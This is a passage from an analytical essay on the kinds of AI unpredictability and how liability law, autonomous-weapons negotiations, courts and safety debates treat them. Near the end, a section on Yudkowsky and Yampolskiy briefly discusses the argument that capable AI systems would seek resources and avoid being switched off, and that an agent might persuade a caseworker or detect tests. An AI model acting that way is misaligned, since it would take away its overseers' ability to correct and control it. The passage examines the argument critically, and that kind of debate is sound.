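Several rules make proof easier. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, which could include the log of the conversation. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court must presume it, though the manufacturer can rebut the presumption. A court can also find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. This could matter for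 software, since every copy of a model has the same weights.

Manufacturers normally have a defence if the defect probably arose after they released the product, but not if it comes from software, including updates, that they still control. If continuous learning substantially modifies an AI system, another recital treats the modified system as entering the market at the time of the change. That date may be hard to identify for a system that changes a little every day.

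A separate defence applies if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, either at release or while the manufacturer still controlled the product. This would rarely help a manufacturer with sampling variation or prompt sensitivity, because repeated and reworded tests can reveal both. It could sometimes help with a new ability or an unfamiliar case, but the defence fails if someone could have discovered the defect, even if nobody predicted it. Before 2025, a developer might have argued that nobody knew to check whether training on insecure code would affect a model's answers about other subjects. That argument has been much weaker since researchers reported that it can.

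### Whether broad wording helps

The UK government defended its broad terms by arguing that rigid definitions quickly become outdated, and that describing AI by what it does would make the rules fit technologies nobody had anticipated. The Law Gazette, a magazine for lawyers, also thought it sensible to avoid a strict definition. Some evidence supports this approach. A 2020 law that listed the known causes of unpredictability might well have left out the abilities that appeared in larger language models soon afterwards.

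Broad wording also suits liability rules. Someone injured by a driverless car should not have to show whether the cause was a random draw or an unusual arrangement of cones. The manufacturer can find out much more easily, and it has a reason to do so if it must pay either way.

It works less well when a provider has to choose tests before anything has gone wrong. Professor Moore represents European trade unions on the committee that writes standards for the AI Act. In the Institute for the Future of Work's *Inside the Black Box* (2025), she says that, in her experience, AI's unpredictability makes it hard to write clear guidelines and standards for companies. She also cites the legal scholar Andrej Savin, who argues that European policymakers pass legal uncertainty on to companies by writing deliberately ambiguous laws.

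Moore treats unpredictability as a single property. She also says an AI system must adapt after release, although the Act says only that it may. She writes that nobody can put a number on a risk if the hazards are unpredictable and the future conditions are unknown. This is fair for unfamiliar conditions, but not for sampling variation. If a system completes enough representative tests without failing, the rule of three gives an upper limit on its failure rate, even though nobody can predict its next answer.

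Her complaint is still a good one when applied to a phrase like "perform consistently". A supplier could reasonably take it to require any of these tests:

| Kind | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Sampling variation | Send each case 20 times and count how often the verdict changes |
| Numerical nondeterminism | Turn off the random draw and compare a quiet server with a busy one |
| Prompt sensitivity | Send 20 wordings of each case, five times each |
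| Out-of-distribution behaviour | Measure accuracy separately for rare and invented types of applicant |
| Capability emergence | Repeat the tests on each new model, and look for unwanted abilities |

With 1,000 cases, the wording test alone would need 100,000 answers, while a simple accuracy test would need 1,000. A supplier that runs only the accuracy test would save a lot of money but might later find that a regulator had expected more testing.

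The 2026 regulation attributes a compliance burden that was "heavier than expected" to late standards and to delays in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures. It doesn't attribute the burden to the Act's wording, but suppliers need more than extra time to know which of these tests to run. The standards could name a test for each kind of unpredictability and say when it applies, without any change to the Act. Standards bodies could revise the list as the technology changes, which would preserve most of the flexibility that defenders of broad wording want.

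## The demand for predictability in autonomous weapons

The EU's AI Act exempts systems that states use only for military purposes. Governments discuss autonomous weapons separately, in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) worked on possible rules, and several of its drafts made predictability a requirement.

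The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* describes autonomous weapons as systems that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. A person may still decide what kind of target the weapon looks for, but doesn't know exactly which object it will hit, or when and where.

### Why the law of war needs forecasts

International humanitarian law, the law on how states may fight, requires commanders to predict the results of an attack. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, quotes the main rules from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Attackers may aim only at military objectives and must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. They must not launch an attack that "may be expected to cause" civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage they anticipate.

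That last rule requires the commander to compare two forecasts before the attack, and a good outcome doesn't excuse a failure to make them. The same protocol also prohibits attacks with weapons whose effects the attacker can't limit as the law requires.

Suppose a commander wants to send a drone into a valley for two hours to destroy tanks. In tests, its image recogniser mistook one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank. If the drone attacks everything it takes for a tank, the expected number of attacks on civilian vehicles is the number it sees multiplied by the share it mistakes:

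```
a quiet day, with vehicles like those in the tests:      20 × 0.001 = 0.02
families fleeing through the valley:                  2,000 × 0.001 = 2
the same, with loads unlike anything in the tests:    2,000 × 0.05  = 100
```

The software is the same in all three cases, and it could be deterministic. Image recognisers usually make no random draw, and controlling the rounding would change the classification only of vehicles almost on the borderline. The forecast changes by a factor of 5,000 because of who is on the road and what their vehicles look like.

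An enemy could cause the same kind of failure on purpose, by building decoys or disguising tanks as lorries. Unlike the families, enemy soldiers would keep changing the disguise until it worked, so an error rate from earlier tests could quickly become useless. Exact repeatability might even help them, since a disguise that fools one drone would probably fool every drone with the same software.

This is why it matters that the December draft requires people to limit an attack's effects as well as anticipate them. The draft lists limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements. If the commander allows the drone three attacks, it can attack at most three vehicles, even in the worst case above. This cap doesn't depend on a forecast, although hitting three families' cars would still be a disaster.

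### Technical and operational unpredictability

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a report by Arthur Holland Michel for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes two kinds of unpredictability. A system is technically unpredictable if it may not perform as well as it did in testing or earlier use. It is operationally unpredictable if people can't anticipate its individual actions. In one of the report's examples, a drone maps a network of tunnels. Even if the drone works flawlessly, its operators can't know exactly what it will do, because they don't know what it will find.

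In the valley, the unfamiliar loads create a technical problem, because the error rate from the tests no longer holds. The crowd of ordinary vehicles creates an operational problem, because the recogniser makes mistakes at the expected rate but encounters more civilians than anyone expected. Testing with more kinds of vehicle would help with the first problem. The commander needs better information about the valley, a smaller area or a shorter mission to address the second.

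Operational unpredictability isn't always a fault. Armed forces want autonomous systems partly because the systems can respond to things operators couldn't foresee, such as a tank behind a hill. Unpredictability becomes a legal problem when the range of possible effects is too wide for a commander to judge whether the attack would be lawful.

Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) use a broader term, the "predictability problem", in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*. Drinkall summarises it as the difficulty of anticipating how AI systems will behave once deployed, even when they work as designed. Drinkall also cites them for the view that thorough evaluation can reduce the problem. The view is most plausible for technical unpredictability, since the commander cannot learn from testing the drone who will be on the road next Tuesday.

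### Does the unpredictability come from training?

Armed forces are starting to use language models for planning. Drinkall writes that these models' "stochastic training process" leads to unpredictable behaviour, but his experiment doesn't test this explanation, and its results point to other causes.

He ran GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 through 30 simulated crises each. In every crisis, one model played all six countries for 14 turns, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from peace talks to air strikes. Five of the actions were attacks on civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp. Llama chose at least one of these in about two-thirds of its crises, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in about a sixth.

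Drinkall didn't retrain any of the models. If each model kept the same weights throughout, randomness in training can't explain why it bombed a hospital in one crisis and not in the next. The random choice of words in its output is a more likely cause. A different choice on the first turn changes what the other five countries respond to, so the two crises diverge. Drinkall also set the crises in three different regions, but this made no statistically significant difference to the number of civilian strikes.

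Training probably explains much of the difference between the three models, but chance in training doesn't necessarily, because the companies used different data, designs and post-training. To isolate chance, Drinkall would have needed several copies of one model that differed only in the training seed, like those Zhao and colleagues trained to study emergence.

The results were also less unpredictable than his description suggests. In the first four turns, the models chose a civilian strike in an average of 2.5 per cent of crises per turn. In the last five turns, the average was 25.3 per cent, with increases for all three models. A planning officer who knew this could expect worse advice late in a long simulated crisis. Applying the percentages to a real war would be much riskier. Half of the available actions were strikes, which Drinkall accepts may have encouraged aggression, and he calls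 for more tests of how the prompts affected the results.

Drinkall also mentions biased data, long conversations and new operating conditions as sources of trouble. The last of these is closest to the commander's problem in the valley. Chance in training matters again when a supplier retrains a weapon's software, because the new version may learn a different rule from the same data. The December draft calls for a new review when a change significantly affects how a weapon finds and attacks targets.

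### How "predictable" entered the 2026 drafts

The December draft already prohibited the use of autonomous weapons if "their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. It also called for tests, including realistic simulations, so that people would understand what the weapons can and can't do. But it didn't use the words "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" or "explainable".

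*GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that some participants in an online consultation in January wanted the group to restore previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of war, describes the draft as it stood in July in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Paragraph 32 kept the ban on using autonomous weapons when nobody can anticipate and limit their effects. Paragraph 39(c) added requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and the functions that identify, select and engage targets had to be "adequately predictable and reliable".

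In August the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, suggested removing "adequately" because it was ambiguous. He also wanted the paragraph to cover the weapons' effects as well as their operation. Including effects brought the requirement closer to what a commander has to forecast, since a drone might pick out tanks exactly as expected and still kill people in a house next to one.

Delegates debated the paragraph in early September. In United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session, Pakistan's representative gave the clearest account of why the text needed all four terms. The table applies that account to the drone:

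| Term | Purpose, according to Pakistan | What it could mean for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | People can anticipate the weapon's behaviour when they decide whether to use it | Operators can say beforehand what it would attack in a given scene |
| Reliability | The weapon behaves that way consistently | It does so in nearly all scenes of that type |
| Traceability | Investigators can establish what happened | It records its images, software version and decisions |
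| Explainability | Investigators can hold individuals accountable | Engineers can show why it took a tractor for a tank |

Predictability and reliability concern the decision to attack, while the last two terms mostly help after the attack. Brazil's delegation made the same distinction, linking the first two to the duty to anticipate and limit effects, and the last two to accountability.

### What the delegations disagreed about

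Several governments objected that the words had no settled meaning. Russia said it couldn't accept them without definitions but offered to help write some. India was willing to work on "predictable" and "reliable" but had reservations about "explainable" and "traceable", because it was unclear what they would require of a weapon's designers. At the next session, according to the United Nations transcript, the United Kingdom said that none of "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" had a distinct legal meaning. It preferred to drop "traceable", which in technical use means that a system's data and decisions can be reconstructed, and so overlaps with "explainable".

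The objection has some force, because a weapons tester who reads only that a drone must be "predictable" doesn't know who has to predict what. But that is a reason to specify both in the rule rather than drop the word. The rule could require the people who plan an attack to state the greatest civilian harm they expect in a particular area and period, and to support that estimate with tests, including some in which a team tries to fool the weapon.

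Other delegations worried about how much predictability the text would require. Türkiye argued that nobody can guarantee absolute predictability for a learning system, or any complex system, and asked to restore "adequately". France, Australia and Singapore also wanted a qualifier, and the United Kingdom proposed "sufficiently". They were right that perfect prediction is impossible, and a literal reading of the unqualified text might rule out every autonomous weapon. But "adequately" leaves the threshold open, since an error rate of one in 1,000 might be adequate for 20 vehicles but far too high for 2,000.

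The United States objected to paragraph 32 on more basic grounds. It could work with the ideas of anticipating and limiting effects, but it considered the paragraph unclear and a new prohibition on something that existing rules already covered. It also said the law contains no abstract duty to understand a weapon. Instead, it proposed testing a weapon's reliability so that people could use it in line with the rules on attacks.

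The ICRC's delegate replied that the group should also spell out how existing law applies to autonomous weapons and add specific measures for them. The delegate pointed to the convention's protocol on mines, which restates general rules in one article and adds detailed restrictions in the next four. This approach seems a better model for people who build and test weapons, because an engineer can't work out from the general rule against indiscriminate attacks which disguises to try on the recogniser.

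### Banning unpredictable weapons

Acheson reports that one delegation at the January consultation wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems outright. The ICRC had recommended a similar ban in 2021 on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

The same weapon can be predictable in one place and not in another. A drone that attacks large warships might have foreseeable effects in an empty stretch of sea but not in a crowded harbour. Paragraph 32 deals with this by prohibiting the use of a weapon in particular circumstances. A ban on the weapon itself makes more sense if no one could foresee its effects in any realistic setting, for example if it could learn to choose new kinds of target during a mission. The December draft dealt with part of that risk separately, by calling on states to prevent weapons from significantly changing their own mission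 parameters without human intervention.

The ICRC now wants two further rules, both of which would make the outside world, rather than the software, easier to predict. One would restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank remains a military objective wherever it goes, but a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry schoolchildren in the afternoon. Target-recognition software could identify the bus correctly both times and still cause an unlawful strike.

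The other rule would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violating the law, because the law protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. A machine that always recognised a uniform could still fail to detect that the person wearing it had surrendered.

The United States regulates its autonomous weapons without a general ban. The 2023 version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. The weapons must complete their engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If they can't, they must stop or get input from an operator. Designers must also minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", which the directive defines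 as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage.

This definition focuses on the result, so it covers a mistaken strike whether the cause was a random draw, an odd load on a tractor or an enemy decoy. It also allows harmless surprises, such as the drone destroying a tank that the commander didn't know was in the valley. Nobody predicted that particular strike, but it was the kind the commander intended. The directive is a department's policy, however, and other countries don't have to follow it.

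### No mandate for a binding treaty

On 3 September, according to that day's United Nations transcript, the chair circulated a revised draft in which he kept the disputed terms and explained what they required. He removed a separate paragraph under which states were not to make or stockpile weapons they couldn't use lawfully. The group adopted its final report by consensus the next day.

He later told a preparatory meeting that the agreed measures for reducing risk depended on one requirement, that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. At the same meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria said the outcome was well below its expectations. It said that a few delegations had introduced far-reaching changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

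The adopted elements don't create a treaty. Shortly before the group adopted its report, Türkiye stated for the record at a United Nations meeting that it accepted the elements on the understanding that they created no new legal obligations. It also said that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding agreement.

The convention's Review Conference decided the next steps in November. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries led the push for a binding protocol, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating it. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. The legal news service Jurist reports that, under the consensus rule, this opposition was sufficient to block a mandate for treaty negotiations.

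On 21 November the conference instead told the expert group to work on an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. Governments will not decide whether to make it binding until the group has drafted it. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

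## How courts and public debate confuse the meanings

The diplomats in Geneva could ask each other what "predictable" meant before they agreed to it, but judges often have to rule on a chatbot's output after a short hearing, and people who argue about AI in public rarely define the word. In many of these arguments, someone makes a true observation about one kind of unpredictability and draws a conclusion about something else.

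### Three answers to one sum

In *Matter of Weber* (Schopf, 2024), a New York court had to decide whether a trustee had harmed her nephew by keeping a house in the Bahamas for too long. The nephew's expert witness, Charles Ranson, estimated what the trust would have earned if it had sold the house in 2004 and invested the money. He had checked his figures with Microsoft's chatbot Copilot, but he couldn't remember what he had asked it or explain how it worked.

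Judge Schopf tried it himself. On three court computers, he asked Copilot what $250,000 invested in a particular fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021:

```
first computer:    $949,070.97
second computer:   $948,209.63
third computer:    a little more than $951,000
```

He accepted that the differences were small but wrote that "the fact there are variations at all calls into question the reliability" of Copilot as a source of evidence.

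The three sums differ by about 0.3 per cent. They correspond to growth of between 8.64 and 8.66 per cent a year, so Copilot could have produced all three by writing a slightly different growth rate each time. The random choice of words is a likely cause. Copilot might also have used different sources each time, and the test couldn't distinguish these explanations.

Schopf inferred unreliability from the variation among the three sums without checking them against the correct answer. Only one answer can be correct, so at least two of the sums were wrong, but the test didn't show by how much. If the fund's records gave $950,000, all three would be close enough for most purposes. If the records gave $830,000, all three would be about $120,000 too high, even though they nearly matched each other.

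Schopf's other reasons were better. Ranson's calculations began more than three years before the trust owned the house, and seemed to leave out taxes and fund fees. Nobody could rerun his Copilot query because he hadn't kept it. Schopf also ruled that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence, and that courts should hold a hearing on whether specialists generally accept the method. In *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, a critic objects that AI needed no special rule because experts already have to explain their methods, whether they use a chatbot or a spreadsheet. That seems right, and the existing requirement would deal directly with the missing query.

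Schopf contrasted Copilot with TrueAllele, DNA software that New York's highest court accepted in 2022 after experts explained its mathematics at a hearing. TrueAllele also uses random sampling, and its figures can differ slightly between runs, but scientists can measure and report the spread. A court that rejected every method with "variations at all" would have to reject TrueAllele too.

### Thirty definitions of one phrase

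In *United States v. Deleon*, decided the same year, a robber pointed a gun at a cashier. Federal sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone, and the appeals court held that its precedents required it to apply that rule. In a separate opinion, Judge Rosenbaum (2024) argued that the precedents were wrong because the dictionary meanings of the two words require some restraint of the body.

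Judge Kevin Newsom agreed. But he knew of no reputable dictionary that defined the whole phrase, so he asked ChatGPT and Claude for its ordinary meaning. Then he asked Claude again and got a slightly different answer, which wouldn't happen with a printed dictionary. Newsom wrote in his own opinion that the difference "rocked me back on my heels".

Newsom had asked the second question in the same chat, so Claude's prompt probably included the first question and its answer. He acknowledges this in a footnote. The two prompts therefore differed, and the new answer didn't have to come from a random draw.

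For a better test, he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same question ten times each, in a new chat every time. The answers varied in length and examples, but they shared what he calls a "common core" of bodily contact, or some device or barrier. One of his clerks also asked the question once at a temperature of zero and got much the same definition.

Newsom correctly explains that chatbots vary their answers by design. He then argues that this variation makes them *more* useful to a judge, because millions of Americans asked what the phrase meant would also give answers that differ in the details but share a core meaning.

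This leaves out where the variation comes from. When one model answers the same question ten times, the spread of its answers depends partly on the temperature setting. Lowering the temperature would make the imagined public look more unanimous, even though Americans' opinions hadn't changed. The spread would match public opinion only if training had reproduced the public's disagreements and later adjustments had preserved them.

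The sample was also small. A model that gave a different definition a quarter of the time would still give ten matching answers in a row in about 6 per cent of such tests:

```
0.75^10 ≈ 0.056
```

So ten matching answers make a common alternative unlikely, but they can easily miss an occasional one.

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) bears on Newsom's analogy because it compares models' answers with people's. The researchers asked 26 models, 20 times each, for 25 legally reasonable amounts, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. They also surveyed 500 people, asking about half of them the same questions and the rest for ideal amounts. The spread of answers differed significantly between models and people on 20 of the 25 questions, usually because the models varied less. Most models said the landlord should give 24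 hours' notice.

Even when the models agreed with each other, they didn't always agree with the public. The models' median answer for the share of profits a carmaker should spend on extra safety features was 5 per cent, while the people's was 15 per cent. The median answers for how long the government may detain an immigrant before deportation were 90 days for the models and 10 days for the people, and the models' answers to this question varied more. Because these questions had numerical answers, they don't show that the models got "physically restrained" wrong, but they do show that a judge can't assume the spread of a model's answers matches the public's.

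*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) raises a more basic problem, that Newsom's method assumes there is one correct answer. Rosenbaum counted at least five other federal appeals courts that read the guideline more narrowly than hers did, and four that read it broadly enough to cover some threats with a gun. Official commentary explains part of that split. Still, nothing in the thirty similar definitions showed that judges had disagreed for decades.

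### What rewording would have added

Repeating a question tests only that wording. Newsom asked for a definition of "physically restrained," but the court had to decide whether a man with a gun had physically restrained a cashier. He could also have asked the model whether pointing a gun at a cashier physically restrains the cashier, whether a cashier who is afraid to move is physically restrained, and whether it would be wrong to describe the cashier that way. The gun question isn't strictly a rewording of his, but it would have been useful because it asks the model to apply the phrase as well as define it. If the model's answer changed with the phrasing, the common core of its answers would reflect one question rather than ordinary English.

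In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind with 138 invented insurance disputes. They asked 15 models whether each policyholder was covered, wording the question nine ways. Some versions swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes", some added "not", and some asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same verdict in every version, compared with about eight expected from coin tosses.

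That result makes the models look worse than they were. A model that always says "yes" and always picks option A would split five to four on every dispute, because "yes" means "covered" in some of the nine forms and "not covered" in others. One of the smallest models split that way on 129 of the 138 disputes. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in at least seven of the nine forms for 125 disputes. One form asked whether the model disagreed that someone was *not* covered, a wording that also confuses people.

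The researchers also inferred each verdict from the probabilities of the answer's first word. They checked this method against a manual reading of the answers, but Hua and colleagues have shown that rigid scoring can exaggerate the effect of wording. All the models are also now old. Even so, the larger Llama models' share of "covered" verdicts changed by about 45 percentage points when they were asked whether they agreed that someone was "not covered" instead of "covered". Purushothama and colleagues warn that a lawyer could try different wordings until one gave the desired answer. Repeating that wording thirty times would then make the answer look very reliable.

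### Consistent answers and correct ones

Repetition tells a court more when a case is close. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, summarised 500 appeals on which the judges had split two to one. They asked three models who should win, 20 times per case, at a temperature of zero:

| Model | Cases in which both sides won at least once | Agreement with the real court |
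|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

A case counts as unstable even if only one answer in 20 differs, so the 43 per cent figure for GPT-4o doesn't mean that its answers were evenly split in all those cases. Claude was far more stable than GPT-4o but no more accurate. A legal expert compared pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis. The answers gave different weight to the same arguments, much as the judges had.

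To measure accuracy, researchers need questions with known answers. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a clause in each of three real contracts and asked readers which of four accounts described what the parties had agreed. Members of the public were right 55 per cent of the time, practising lawyers and judges 59 per cent, and six newer models 88 per cent. The models did about as well on another 119 contracts. These results are much better evidence for using models in court than thirty matching definitions, because researchers could check the answers against the contracts.

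The same experiments show that agreement among answers doesn't prove they are correct. All six models failed on the same five of the 119 contracts. In a dispute over unsold bottles, 84 runs correctly concluded that the buyer had to pay. When asked at what price, none of them picked the right option, and 81 picked the same wrong one. A judge who repeated the price question would have seen the same wrong answer almost every time. People did much better on that question.

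Arbel and Hoffman also tested a change of framing by asking, in separate sessions, whether one party should win and whether the other should. The two answers were consistent only about 85 per cent of the time.

A judge could also compare different models. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026), six models applied written rules to Korean support conversations. Five of the six agreed with themselves across three runs at 0.85 or higher, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. When they gave only a verdict, models from different companies agreed with each other at just 0.55 with rules in Korean and 0.71 with rules in English.

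Context also matters. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) reports that, depending on the model, 65 to 79 per cent of rules got significantly different verdicts when presented in a full set instead of alone. The verdicts were almost always more lenient with the full set. Newsom asked about two words by themselves, whereas the judges had to read them inside a guideline with official commentary.

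### "Hard to predict" in the safety debate

At a summit in England in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a statement about the risks of advanced AI. Their statement, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), says that the most capable models' abilities are "not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict".

The "therefore" is premature because "not fully understood" could mean two things. If it means that nobody can explain how the models work inside, it describes opacity, and people can often forecast things they can't explain. METR, for example, has extended its trend in task length without knowing how a model completes any of the tasks. If it means that nobody has properly measured what current models can do, the conclusion is much better supported, because a forecaster with no starting point can't extend a trend. Research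 into models' inner workings would address the first problem, and more testing would address the second. The signatories supported both, but the sentence doesn't show which problem they had in mind.

The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, written for the same summit, called the *risks* "complex and hard to predict". Risks also depend on what criminals, companies and governments do with a model, which even a perfect forecast of its abilities would not reveal.

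*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues that dangerous abilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected, both during development and after release, and calls this the "unexpected capabilities problem". The term combines two problems. A developer may fail to forecast an ability before training, or may fail to notice it in a finished model. Testing before release, which the paper recommends, can solve only the second. The paper also notes that average performance tends to improve smoothly and that researchers dispute the evidence for sudden jumps.

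The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which an international group of experts wrote for governments, separates the problems better. Its summary distinguishes the unpredictable emergence of abilities, the poor understanding of models' inner workings, and the "evaluation gap", which means that tests before release don't reliably show how a system will perform in real use. A developer can then make progress on one of these problems without claiming to have solved the others.

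Engineers can make the opposite mistake and reduce every kind of unpredictability to the one they know how to fix. A 2025 blog post summarising Thinking Machines Lab's work on batches called batch size the primary source of AI unpredictability. But the lab had turned off the random draw to isolate the effect of batches. When a chatbot runs with the draw on, the draw usually causes much more of the variation between answers to identical requests. The post also suggested that batches might explain why some users found a coding assistant less reliable during the day. Batch size can change an answer by changing how numbers are rounded, but there is no obvious reason why this should make daytime answers worse.

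### A cleverer player's next move

Some predictions about advanced AI rest on a separate argument that doesn't depend on randomness, rounding or unfamiliar data. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about dangers from advanced AI, made it in two 2008 essays, *Expected Creative Surprises* and *Belief in Intelligence*. An amateur can't foresee all the moves of former world chess champion Garry Kasparov, because anyone who could would play as well as he does. But the amateur can be confident that Kasparov will win.

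Suppose the amateur guesses 40 per cent of Kasparov's moves correctly, and the game lasts 40 moves:

```
chance of guessing every move:   0.4^40 ≈ 1 in 10,000,000,000,000,000
confidence that Kasparov wins:   over 99%
```

Yudkowsky distinguishes this from randomness by imagining a player who picks moves at random, using the amateur's probabilities for what Kasparov would do. These moves would be just as hard to guess, but the player would lose to a strong opponent.

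Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, turned the idea into a short proof in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). If a person could predict every decision of a more intelligent system, they could make the same decisions and would therefore be as intelligent as the system, which contradicts the assumption that the system is more intelligent. He accepts that people might still predict some decisions, or do better than chance.

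Yampolskiy's proof ignores the tools a predictor might use. A poor chess player with an exact copy of a deterministic chess program can foresee all its moves by running the copy first. Yampolskiy's defenders could reply that this doesn't help with a dangerous system, because running the copy may itself be dangerous and a test may differ from the real situation in ways the system can detect. That is a fair reply about some future systems, but it concerns practical limits of testing that the proof doesn't establish.

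People can also limit what a system does without predicting each step. Kasparov can't move a bishop like a knight, however brilliant he is. Similarly, even a very clever agent can't stop the cleaner's payments directly without access to the payments system. It might still persuade a caseworker to stop them, so the protection depends on which routes people thought to close.

The most important gap concerns goals. The amateur can predict the result because Kasparov wants to win. People who know that an AI system is very capable still can't predict what it will achieve unless they also know what it is trying to do. Yudkowsky argues elsewhere that systems with many different goals would all have reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. That may be right, but it is a separate claim with its own evidence for and against.

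A chatbot's contradictory answers don't support the chess argument either. Kasparov's moves surprise an amateur because they are better than the ones the amateur considered. An assistant that tells the cleaner that she qualifies and her neighbour that he doesn't is wrong about at least one of them.

### How people judge predictability

The public may find these differences hard to see from experience. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) developed a questionnaire in which people rate six statements, such as "The system behaves in a predictable manner", from 1 to 7. They then had 200 people predict the output of a program that classifies the sentiment of text. They varied how random the program was and whether it explained its output.

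More randomness made people's predictions worse, but it didn't lower their ratings of how predictable the program was. Explanations changed the ratings without making the predictions more accurate. Still, people who found the program more predictable tended to predict it better, whereas greater trust in the program tended to go with worse predictions.

The questionnaire may account for part of the effect of explanations. One of its statements, "I can tell the reasons for the system's decisions", is about opacity, so an explanation could raise that rating without helping people predict the next output. An office that added explanations to its assistant's answers might likewise find that applicants felt surer of the assistant's next answer but were wrong about it just as often. But this was one experiment with a simple program, and a chatbot could produce different results.

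In earlier interviews, some participants associated a little unpredictability with a more powerful system. One wanted AI to be "just unpredictable enough". People who think this way might take random variation as a sign of intelligence, which would be the same mistake as in the chess example.

### Four conclusions that don't follow

The argument that nobody can govern a system whose answers vary is mistaken. Nevada requires slot machines to pay back at least 75 per cent of the money bet, on average, although nobody knows what the next spin will pay. A regulator could similarly set a maximum error rate for a benefits assistant. An average limit won't be enough where the law entitles claimants to equal treatment, or where a single error could kill someone. Those cases need additional rules, which are still possible when answers vary.

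Turning off a model's randomness does not guarantee that it is safe. Arbel and Hoffman set the temperature to zero wherever the provider allowed it, and the models still made the same mistake about the bottles 81 times.

Evidence that new models surprise their developers doesn't show that a model already in service will do the same. The evidence on emergence compares different models, and a model whose weights stay fixed doesn't gain abilities over time. Its users can still discover abilities that testers missed, or extend its abilities with new tools and better prompts. A supplier may also put a new model behind the same product name. To know which surprises to expect, an office should therefore ask whether the model, its tools or its users have changed.

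It is a mistake to conclude from smooth average progress that no particular ability will come as a surprise. Any one skill is a small part of the average, which is why GPT-3's jump in arithmetic didn't disturb the smooth trend. An ability to help someone make a biological weapon could be just as hard to see in the average.

### When one word is enough

A real failure may involve more than one kind of unpredictability. Suppose an applicant is paid in goods, and the assistant's training data contained nothing similar. The model might then give "qualify" and "cannot" almost equal probabilities. Its answer would vary from run to run with random sampling on, and even with sampling off, a rounding difference or a slight change of wording could decide it. To the office, this would look like a randomness problem, although the cause was an unfamiliar case. Something similar may explain why models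 changed sides at a temperature of zero in appeals that had also divided the judges.

New abilities also make random variation in a model's replies more serious. A one-in-a-million reply matters much more if the model can now write working instructions for a weapon or has gained access to a bank account.

Sometimes nobody knows the cause yet. A caseworker who has seen the assistant give two contradictory answers can truthfully call it unpredictable before anyone has investigated. At Bletchley, governments as different as those of the United States and China could agree that they didn't know what was coming, but they might not have agreed on a list of five reasons. Schopf was also right to be wary of a calculation that no one in the courtroom could explain.

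Using "unpredictable" for several meanings becomes a problem when somebody has to decide what counts as an improvement. If Ranson had returned with a chatbot that gave the same sum on every computer, he would have answered Schopf's complaint about variation without showing that the sum was right.

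## Which governance tools address which kind

A benefits office writing a contract or a government writing a rule needs tools that address the kind of unpredictability it is worried about. Otherwise, it can make the same mistake as a court that asks only for matching sums.

In the table below, a tool "removes" a kind of unpredictability if it can get rid of some or all of it, "measures" it if it gives evidence of how much there is, and "limits the harm" if it reduces the damage from failures. "No effect" means the tool does none of these.

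| Tool | Sampling variation | Numerical nondeterminism | Prompt sensitivity | Out-of-distribution behaviour | Capability emergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning off the random draw | Removes | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Deterministic serving | No effect | Removes | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Records of versions, settings and seeds | Measures | Measures | No effect | No effect | No effect |
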